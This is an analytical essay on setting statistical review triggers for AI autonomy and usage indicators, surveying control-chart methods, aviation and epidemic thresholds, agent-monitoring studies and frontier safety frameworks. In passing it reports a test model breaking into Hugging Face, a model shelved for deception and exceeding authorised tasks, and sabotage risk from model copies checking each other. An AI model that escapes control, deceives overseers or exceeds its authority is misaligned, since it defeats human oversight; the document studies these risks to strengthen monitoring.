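Trend is the most obvious cause of false alarms. Claude Code's longest turns grew by about 4% a week in late 2025. If ordinary weekly variation had a standard deviation of 7%, the trend alone would carry the indicator past a three-standard-deviation limit in about five weeks, and the chart would then signal an alarm nearly every week. Seasonal swings, such as those around holidays, are another problem.

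Correlation between one week and the next is harder to see. A large customer that runs long jobs this week will probably run them next week too. If the correlation is 0.5, the EWMA varies about 1.5 times as much as the formula assumes, so a stable indicator would be outside its limits in about 5.5% of weeks instead of 0.3%.

A developer can deal with much of this by charting the difference between each reading and a forecast:

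1. Fit a model to past readings that includes the trend and any seasonal pattern. Logarithms suit durations, and log-odds suit shares.
2. Record the forecast for each week before the week begins.
3. Subtract the forecast from the actual reading and divide by the standard deviation of past forecast errors.
4. Enter the result in a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM.

If the forecast for turn duration is 40 minutes and forecasts are typically off by 7%, an actual figure of 46 minutes is about two standard deviations high. With k = 0.5, it adds about 1.5 to the CUSUM.

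The developer should keep the forecasting model fixed for about a quarter. If it refits the model every week, the forecast will follow a slow drift and hide it, as a rolling average does. The developer should also check that the forecast errors are not correlated from week to week. Growth that follows the forecast will never set off the chart, so the developer also needs a fixed level that triggers a review.

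### Many indicators at once

A trigger set three standard deviations from the baseline gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings of a stable indicator, or once in seven years if the developer reads it weekly. Twenty independent indicators would together give one about every 18 weeks. With the trigger at two standard deviations, they would give almost one a week.

The developer could bring 20 indicators back to one false alarm in 370 weeks by widening each limit to about 3.8 standard deviations. A jump of three standard deviations in one indicator would then set off that indicator's trigger in 21% of weeks, compared with 50% before.

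Another option is to require several indicators to move together. The table compares two rules for 20 independent indicators that have similar false-alarm rates.

| | Any one beyond 3 standard deviations | At least three beyond 2 standard deviations in the same week |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a false alarm | 1 in 19 | 1 in 17 |
| Chance of firing in a week when one indicator jumps by 4 | 85% | 21% |
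| Chance of firing in a week when ten indicators rise by 1.5 each | 51% | 73% |

Requiring several indicators to change before a review works better for broad changes. For example, if users gradually trust the agent more, auto-approval, turn duration and running time could all rise together. The rule works poorly for a change that appears in only one indicator. A fault that makes an agent delete files could leave the other 19 indicators unchanged. A developer should therefore let any indicator that counts severe events trigger a review by itself.

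Real usage indicators are also correlated. If a developer counts turn duration, daily running time and output tokens separately, one busy week for heavy users can move all three, and the rule will count one fluctuation three times. The *Mahalanobis distance* adjusts for this by measuring how unusual a combination of readings is, given how the indicators normally move together.

Suppose that turn duration and daily running time have a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above their means, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2.5, which is unremarkable. If turn duration is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and running time is 1.5 below, the squared distance is 22.5, far above the 9.2 that a stable pair exceeds 1% of the time. Neither reading would set off a separate trigger at two standard deviations, but together they suggest that people have changed how they use the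 agent or that the logs are faulty. The distance does not show which indicator moved or whether the change was for the worse, so reviewers would still need the separate charts.

### Alert levels in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, has formal guidance on this kind of trigger. It suggests calculating alert levels from an indicator's own recent history. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* uses annual accident rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Their average is 3 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the next year's alert levels are 3.5, 4 and 4.5, at one, two and three standard deviations above the average.

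The method is easy to apply, but a bad year makes later alert levels more lenient. If the fifth year's rate were 5, it would exceed all three levels. If the four-year window then moved forward to include that year, the top alert level for the sixth year would rise from 4.5 to about 6.4. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) acknowledges that volatile data usually produce a more lenient trigger.

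In the manual, crossing a trigger starts an evaluation or a decision and doesn't necessarily mean that anything has failed. A review trigger for AI would work in much the same way. Higher alert levels often correspond to more senior decision makers and more urgent action. ICAO does not require a trigger level for every indicator, and the manual warns that triggers were designed for purely technical systems, such as aircraft engines, and are less reliable where people interact with technology. This warning applies especially to autonomy indicators, because they largely record what people choose to do.

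*Maintaining an Acceptable Level of Safety Performance at the Airport* (2026) describes how Split Airport in Croatia applied the method to 25 indicators from 2015 to 2024. The airport calculated monthly rates and set each year's alert levels from the previous year. An alert required three consecutive months above the lowest level, two above the middle level or one above the highest. If the data were independent and normally distributed, and the airport knew the true averages, these rules would give about one or two false alarms a year across all 25 indicators. In practice, the airport estimated each average from only 12 readings.

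Six of the 25 indicators missed their annual targets at some point in the decade. The study attributes the misses to causes such as construction work, busy summers and staff shortages. This is weaker evidence than a test against known problems would be, because the study found the explanations afterwards and two of its four authors work for the airport. The study acknowledges that the method assumes normally distributed data and steady conditions, ignores seasons, and can react to short-term noise in busy indicators.

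Alert levels are especially hard to set for rare events. Split recorded only three communication problems in 11 years, and none in 2015. The formula would therefore set all three alert levels for 2016 at zero, and the single problem in September 2016 would exceed them all. A developer that counts serious irreversible actions would have the same difficulty, and would do better to review each one than to calculate a standard deviation from a series of zeros.

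### Epidemic thresholds

Public health offers better evidence on performance, because researchers can run an algorithm on data that contain known outbreaks. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* compared several methods at false-alarm rates of about 5% and 1%. The table shows the share of 64 relatively small outbreaks that each of three methods detected.

| Method | About 5% false alarms | About 1% false alarms |
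|---|---|---|
| EARS C3, a widely used outbreak algorithm | 97% | 27% |
| CUSUM for counts, 28-day baseline | 94% | 77% |
| Hidden Markov model, 14-day baseline | 100% | 94% |

A hidden Markov model estimates whether the disease is currently in a normal or an outbreak state. The three methods perform almost equally well at the higher false-alarm rate, but EARS C3 misses nearly three quarters of the outbreaks at the lower one. In this study, the chosen false-alarm rate affected performance more than outbreak size did. A developer should therefore compare methods at the false-alarm rate it intends to use.

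A method can also detect nearly every change but detect many of them late. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* tested algorithms on outbreaks of a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. At a rate of about one false alarm every 200 days, CUSUM with a 28-day baseline eventually detected all the outbreaks, but only 60% in the first week. At about one false alarm every 1,000 days, the best method detected only 27% in the first week. CUSUM was generally more sensitive with a longer baseline, which puts developers of new products at a disadvantage because they have little past data.

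These tests also depend on what counts as a correct alarm. *Can epidemic detection systems at the hospital level complement regional surveillance networks*, a French study of influenza, counted an alert as correct if it began during an outbreak or was already active when one started. The study took its reference dates for outbreaks from the Serfling method, which estimates the normal seasonal level of illness and sets a threshold above it. No comparable reference exists for autonomy indicators, so a developer would have to decide in advance which findings, such as a gap in monitoring or a change in users' habits, make a review count as justified.

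In the meantime, a developer could borrow a technique from *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms* (Kuang, Yang and colleagues, 2012), which inserted simulated outbreaks into Chinese disease surveillance data. The developer could add artificial changes to a year of its own usage records, such as a rise of half a percentage point a week in the auto-approve share, and count how often and how quickly each trigger fires. Running the same triggers on the unaltered records would give a rough false-alarm rate, although some of those alarms might reflect real changes that nobody noticed at the time.

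### Monitoring studies on AI agents

Researchers have started to apply similar methods to AI agents, mostly to detect faults while an agent is working. The most detailed proposal, Shukla's *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025), combines about 15 metrics into five scores: capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and economic impact. It compares each score with its own EWMA and uses the Mahalanobis distance to check all five together. Shukla recommends calibrating the system during a quiet period of normal operation.

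Shukla tested the system on simulated agent workflows with four kinds of planted problem, including agents that drifted from their goals. These are the results for goal drift, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Average delay | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| EWMA only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| Both combined | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

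The results suggest that separate and joint checks complement each other, but Shukla acknowledges that the simulations are simplified. The reported detection times are also inconsistent. The table implies that the combined method was 6.7 seconds faster than fixed thresholds, while the text gives a range of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all the planted problems. The study included 8,400 events from a real workplace assistant but does not report detection results for them separately. If 0.9% of those events triggered false alarms, the system would produce about 76 in two weeks.

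The design also adds each new score to the EWMA before comparing the two, which pulls the average towards the new score. With Shukla's default setting of λ = 0.25, a score must therefore be more than four standard deviations from the previous average to exceed a limit of three. The system rescales its metrics against a moving window, so it could miss a change that develops over months. It was built to catch problems within seconds, and its results are of little use for deciding how to monitor quarterly trends in delegation.

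Evidence on longer periods is scarce. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence and behaviour remain valid over time. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes machine-readable rules for agents in which crossing a threshold starts an audit or escalation. An automatic validator checks that the rules are complete and consistent, but a threshold that passes this check can still raise frequent false alarms.

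Mirto and colleagues use an invented example to show how little one can learn from a short record. An industrial agent makes 25 recommendations, two of them unsafe, at a plant whose threshold for unsafe recommendations is 2%. The observed rate is 8%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 25%. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the recommendations as independent, and successive actions in one session seldom are.

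In a session with only 25 recommendations, a single unsafe one makes 4%, so a 2% threshold allows none. An agent with a true unsafe rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the limit, would still cross the threshold in about 12% of such sessions. If crossing it shut the agent down, the plant would often stop a system that met the plant's own standard.

Mirto and colleagues therefore recommend using rate thresholds to decide when to escalate and when to revalidate a system, but not as the only reason to block it. A single action that breaks a hard safety rule should be blocked immediately, whatever the average rate. For example, a developer can start a review when unattended sessions rise, but the decision to stop an agent from deleting a customer's database should depend on that action alone.

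## Review triggers in present frameworks and laws

Large AI developers already have many duties to reassess their systems. Most of these duties are triggered by a date, a new model release, a test result or an incident. A few depend on how people use a system, but none of the rules described here sets a level or rate of use that triggers a review.

The rules also concern very severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in the EU and California, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that deletes one customer's database is far below either threshold, so a developer could see many more such accidents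 without having to act under these rules.

### The calendar

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic may include information from after the coverage date but does not promise that this information will be complete.

The August 2026 report, for example, covered events only through July 15, so the policy did not require it to consider Claude Code's switch to auto mode a month later. A Risk Report might not analyze a change made on July 16 until mid-February 2027, about seven months later. In that time, an indicator that doubled every 118 days, as Claude Code's longest turns did in late 2025, would reach about three and a half times its starting value.

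A shorter interval can make testing less thorough. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had completed its latest round three days late. It extended the interval to six months because the old schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Under the new rule, Anthropic had to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from later training, so rapid growth could trigger a reassessment before six months had passed.

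OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its Model Report, the document that records its risk assessment, for its most capable models. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

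The first exception is a problem for anyone who wants to track use. Suppose a model has the same capabilities in July as in January, but customers now run three times as many unattended sessions. The six-month check would not require a new report. OpenAI would have to update the report only under its separate rule on changes in use, discussed below.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also requires reviews at set intervals. Large developers must review their published frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The reporting schedule does not depend on how much internal use has changed.

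### New models and changed products

The most familiar review trigger is a model's release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of evaluations among the features these policies share, and gives examples such as testing before deployment, during training and after deployment.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, including in system cards. The comparison covers only capability, so Anthropic would not have to publish another analysis if an existing model gained ten times as many users or if those users stopped supervising it.

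OpenAI's version trigger is broader. The *Preparedness Framework* applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to deploy externally, and to agents that substantially extend the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only its own staff use. It also applies to an existing model if OpenAI changes the deployment conditions so much that the model's earlier capability or safeguard report is "no longer reasonably applicable". Such changes include letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features.

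A change like Claude Code's move to auto mode might qualify as a significant new feature under such a rule. A gradual rise in the number of users who turn off approval prompts probably would not qualify, even if it had the same effect on supervision, because OpenAI's examples are all changes that the developer makes.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, has a similar limit. The company assesses a new frontier model at its first external release, and a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

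SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial and which criteria lead them to update the framework. A developer could include a usage figure among those criteria, but the law does not require one.

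The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system, such as one that employers use to screen job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". The term means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A growing habit of accepting the system's recommendations unread would not normally count, because the system itself has not changed. Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

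### Capability results

Anthropic's policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed. The risks covered are those from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and from automated research. The policy sets no deadline for making the determination. If staff started using a model on March 1 and the company made its determination on June 1, the analysis would be due on July 1, four months after use began.

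OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use early warnings. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. A group of senior staff then decides whether the model has reached that level or needs deeper study, such as testing by outside experts. Google DeepMind's tests have an *alert threshold*, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level. The company can test more often or adjust the threshold if rapid progress makes the safety margin inadequate.

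Anthropic once had a similar warning for autonomy. In October 2024, it turned its threshold for models that can replicate and adapt on their own into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically apply higher safety standards. The checkpoint was based on capability, but it is the nearest precedent in these frameworks for a trigger that only starts a review of autonomy.

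Companies have found it hard to attach heavier consequences to capability levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said that preset levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were still running when more powerful models became available. Regular Risk Reports avoid some of this difficulty because Anthropic must publish them whether or not it can tell that a model has crossed a level.

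OpenAI has warned the public about a model before confirming that it met a risk threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By September 1, it had gathered more evidence and decided that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

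Later that month, a test result stopped a release. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

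The decision is good evidence that an internal test can stop a commercial release. It is weaker evidence that a published threshold can, because the reports refer to company standards without giving the score the model needed or got. The tests also took place before release, so they could catch a model that exceeds its authority but not customers who later give a well-behaved model too much authority.

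Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. The same reasoning supports a rate trigger, but Anthropic's policy has no numerical rule linking the speed of its safeguards to a pause. The closest it has is a threshold for accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the day before Anthropic said it had met that threshold, it published a system card saying that its newest released model had not met it.

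### Incidents

An incident can expose a gap that tests and scheduled reports missed. During testing in summer 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident and the evidence about Astra as the two developments that showed the growing risk.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the breach by pausing about two weeks of reinforcement learning, putting its largest training run on hold and starting to rewrite the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI also began requiring a new kind of monitoring for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. The monitoring examines every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying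 activity and uses roughly 20% more computing power.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If a company decides which models to monitor by how capable it expects them to be, an underestimate also removes the monitoring that might have revealed the error. A rule based on what the model was allowed to do, such as run code unattended for hours, might have required monitoring anyway.

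In California, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some incidents qualify before anyone is hurt, such as when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting. Under the EU Code, developers have between two and 15 days to make their first report, depending on the type of harm.

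These duties are particularly weak for autonomous agents, because someone has to notice the incident first. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employee reports and user feedback among the ways it might learn of one. As users leave more sessions unattended, they have fewer chances to see a mistake as it happens. Reports could therefore stay flat or fall while mistakes increase, and a developer that relied only on reported incidents might conclude that its product had become safer.

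### Changes in use

The clearest duty to respond to changes in use comes from the EU. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined", it must carry out a risk assessment and update the Model Report as appropriate. OpenAI's three examples are a material change in capabilities through further training, a serious incident, and use of the model or integration into OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk.

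A usage trend could meet this test, because the rule requires neither a new model nor an accident. But the rule sets no numerical threshold, comparison period or deadline for noticing the change. If unattended sessions tripled, OpenAI would decide whether the increase was material, and an outsider would struggle to show that the decision was wrong. The duty also covers only models subject to the AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published this framework on May 28 and said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

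OpenAI also has to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions could already include a level of usage. For example, if the company accepts a risk because its reviewers can examine every serious alert, the justification would no longer hold once agent activity produced more alerts than they could read.

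Under the *Preparedness Framework*, if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. A fall in the share of dangerous commands that people stop would be such evidence, provided OpenAI had counted human approval as a safeguard.

The same framework now gives autonomy itself a lower priority. An earlier version had a category called Model Autonomy. The 2025 version split it up and made only AI self-improvement a Tracked Category, with formal thresholds. "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, became a Research Category because OpenAI judged that the threat was not yet well enough understood. OpenAI studies Research Categories while it develops better ways to measure them. Real-world use of agents has grown a great deal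 since April 2025, so that reason may be out of date.

Developers in the EU should already have some of the data for a usage trigger. The Code requires them to monitor general-purpose models with systemic risk after release, and suggests methods such as collecting user feedback and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, includes close monitoring of models' behaviour during internal deployment. Such monitoring becomes a review trigger only once someone decides which reading requires action.

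Anthropic's policy can require a Risk Report to cover a model because of how the company uses it internally. The reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including, at a minimum, any that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The policy does not define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous", so if 500 agents run experiments all week and a researcher looks at a summary every Friday, the company could argue that the rule applies or that it doesn't.

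It is also unclear whether such use starts the 30-day deadline for an analysis between reports. Applying the deadline here would be consistent, since it depends on nearly the same test of significantly greater risk. But the sentence about autonomous research appears only in the rules on the scope of Risk Reports.

A Risk Report can also cover changes in supervision because Anthropic must follow the safeguards it has described, or track and report noteworthy deviations. The August report's appendix on monitoring internal use includes reviews of code changes. If staff began to approve those changes without reading them, the next report would arguably have to mention it. But the policy lets Anthropic judge whether a deviation is noteworthy, and a drop of a few percentage points a month in the share of changes that staff read may never seem noteworthy.

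### How could reliance be measured?

The main table in Anthropic's policy lists each "Capability or usage threshold", but only the row on high-stakes settings refers to how much people depend on AI. It covers systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these features must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, this threshold will apply mostly within AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tested.

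The row includes no measure of reliance. The amount of AI output is a poor substitute because people may check all of it. A better measure for this kind of risk would be the share of important work that is put to use without any person having checked it. The table uses invented figures for changes to a company's model-training code to show how this share could differ from the share that AI produces.

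| Changes per week | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Written by agents | 900 | 950 |
| Written by agents and read by a person | 300 | 190 |
| Written by agents and checked only by another copy of the model | 500 | 700 |
| Written by agents and not checked | 100 | 60 |
| **Share written by agents** | **90%** | **95%** |
| **Share written by agents that no person read** | **60%** | **76%** |

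The agents' share of the code rises by only five points, and the number of unchecked changes falls, but the share that depends entirely on AI rises by 16 points. A check by another copy of the model may be very useful for catching ordinary bugs, but it is much weaker against sabotage because both copies could have the same hidden flaw. In its policy, Anthropic warns that once AI does much of the work behind risk assessments, analysts should consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

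Another way to measure dependence is to see how much work staff finish when the system is unavailable. If a company's staff finish 80% of their usual work during a day without the model, they rely on it much less than if they finish 20%. A single day can exaggerate dependence because people may postpone tasks, so a longer outage would be more informative. This measure matters for safety because a company that cannot work without a model will be reluctant to switch it off after an incident.

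Agents' access should be measured separately from their number, because 50 agents that can edit safety tests may matter more than 50,000 that draft emails. A company could list the systems where sabotage would do the most damage, such as training data, safety tests and monitoring software, and measure its reliance on agents separately for each.

Even with good measures, Anthropic's threshold would work poorly as a trigger for repeated reviews. Once it is reached, Anthropic plans to describe the models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. The August report already has a long section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, including Claude's review of the risk assessment. The policy has no second level that would require an earlier or deeper analysis if reliance then doubled.

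### Outside auditors

Almost all of these rules let the developer decide whether a trigger has been met. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29, 2026, could add more outside checks. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

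The companies must set up a process by these dates, and the standards will determine what the auditors examine. If the standards cover only whether a company followed its own policy, an auditor could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without checking whether unattended use had tripled since the last one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. He also reports that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry, and he proposes that legislation should require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development. Evaluators inside a company would be well placed to notice a change in how its staff use agents, but they would need an agreed baseline to show that the change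 was large enough to matter.

| Rule | Trigger | Baseline | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Report | Calendar | Previous report | Every 3 to 6 months | Published risk assessment |
| Anthropic, public release | Significantly more capable model | All models with publicly analysed risks | On deployment | Published analysis |
| Anthropic, internal model | Finding of significantly greater risk | All models with publicly analysed risks | 30 days after the finding | Published analysis |
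| Anthropic, high-stakes settings | High reliance, with access and capability | None stated | Next Risk Report | Account of capabilities, monitoring and risk |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Significant change in deployment conditions | Existing capability and safeguard reports | Before deployment | New tests, and safeguards if needed |
| OpenAI, six-month check | Calendar | Last Model Report | Every 6 months | Decision on whether to update |
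| OpenAI, change in use | Use or integration materially raises risk | Original basis for accepting the risk | None stated | Risk assessment and updated report as appropriate |
| Google DeepMind | Test result reaches alert threshold | Critical capability level | None stated | Closer assessment and a response plan |
| EU Code, incidents | Serious incident | None | 2 to 15 days for first report | Report to authorities |
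| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report to authorities |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | None | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Report to the state |
| White House accord | Agreed date | None | December 31, 2026 | Internal safety team and outside auditor |

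## Drafting a review clause for autonomy indicators

A developer could add a usage trigger to its safety framework in a single clause. Many frameworks already use a suitable form, the *if-then commitment*: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In a usage clause, the developer would commit to a review if an autonomy indicator reached a given reading.

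Karnofsky warned that if-then commitments may not suit risks that build up through many small incidents, and that companies may handle such risks better by noticing and reacting. A gradual loss of supervision is one such risk. A review clause avoids much of this difficulty because it commits the developer to notice and react by a deadline but lets it choose a safeguard once the facts are known.

### The parts of a clause

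The clause has to define the indicator precisely enough that two employees would count the same sessions. Karnofsky (2026) reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic staff disagreed about what the company's "ASL-3" security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even skilled insiders with authorised access from stealing a model. Others assumed a lower bar, which Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met without one of the main measures it built for the standard. A usage clause could cause similar disagreement if, for example, it did not say how to count a session in which the user approves three actions and then turns off approval prompts. The clause also has to state which products and users it covers and which statistic the company reports.

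The developer must also be able to collect the data. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied eight criteria for escalating AI incidents to ten documented cases. They found that triggers depend on definitions, and that definitions depend on data that someone holds. A trigger based on Anthropic's API sessions would fail this requirement, because the company cannot reliably identify those sessions.

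A clearly defined threshold can still be almost impossible to measure. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop where 20 experts agreed on two thresholds for autonomous AI research. A company crosses the first when going without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. No company is likely to run that experiment, so the paper suggests indirect indicators: how much code agents write, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. It gives no values for these indicators. It proposes no metric for the second threshold, at which agents could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help. The paper calls both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action",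 so the workshop offers candidate indicators but no evidence of how a trigger would perform.

The baseline needs a number and a date, and the trigger should respond to change. Gomez and colleagues point out that if a harm is continuous, a trigger based on its presence would always be on. They recommend *tolerances*, which banks use for fraud losses. Staff escalate when losses move outside an agreed range. No AI framework had adopted this principle when they wrote. They also cite EU rules for financial firms, whose thresholds for a computer failure include affecting 10% of users or 100,000 clients. Pairing a share with a count would suit autonomy indicators too.

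Someone has to declare that a trigger has been met, and that person may be under pressure not to. Karnofsky writes that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He had led the development of the new policy he was defending, so he had a reason to stress the old one's faults. But the admission is unflattering to his employer, and GovAI describes the same incentive. A usage clause can reduce the pressure by basing the declaration on a simple calculation and keeping its immediate consequence mild.

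METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leading companies, assigns its tests to a named role or team. If a model reaches a threshold, that team must notify the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the organisation, which makes an unwelcome result hard to conceal. Under the template, the developer also halts further frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting its evaluation that its security is adequate. For a usage review, a much lighter consequence than a halt would be enough, such as holding back releases that reduce supervision until the review is finished.

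The clause should also list the questions that the review must answer:

1. Did people's behaviour change, or did the mix of users, the product or the definition?
2. Which users, tasks and versions account for most of the change?
3. Can people and monitors still find and stop mistakes at the new level of use?
4. Where will the indicator be in three months if the trend continues?
5. Does any safeguard in the framework depend on an assumption that no longer holds?

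The possible outcomes of a review should be steps the company can take within weeks or months, such as hiring reviewers, extending monitoring or changing a default setting. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with pushing many teams to build strong defences, in areas such as biological weapons, against *jailbreaks* (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). He thinks this worked because the goal was "ambitious but achievable". Staff prepared less urgently for the next safety level, which they generally took to include protecting models from state-backed attackers, because nobody saw a plausible way to reach it in time.

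Publication can discourage a company from changing its practices even when no rule forbids it. After Anthropic published a report on its jailbreak defences, staff who discussed changing them often remarked that "we'll have to explain why in our next update". A developer should therefore publish its indicator readings even when none has reached its trigger, so that outsiders can see when one is getting close.

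Finally, the clause needs a rule for how it can be amended. Under METR's template, a committee approves any update at least two weeks before the company adopts it, and the company publishes the update with a changelog.

### Planned changes

Some changes, such as a new default setting, are the developer's own decision. Medical regulators have a procedure for this kind of change. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) invites makers of AI medical devices to submit a plan that describes the changes they expect to make, how they will develop and test them, and what the effects will be. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved device must be consistent with the plan, and the device must remain safe and effective.

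An AI developer could use a similar plan for a new default. Before launch, it would write down the expected effect on each indicator and the range it would accept. A reading outside that range would start a new review.

The evidence on these plans is thin but useful. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, and its makers also tested it for non-inferiority to the previous version in subgroups of patients. Few companies use the plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, and *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, found them in 30 of 295 clearances in 2025.

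One reason may be that a plan covers only changes that the maker can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee changes. An AI developer knows when it will change a default, but not how its customers' habits will drift, so a plan can supplement usage triggers but not replace them. The plan also has to be specific, because a plan to "improve default settings" would cover almost anything. The EU AI Act exempts changes defined in advance from a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

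### An illustrative clause

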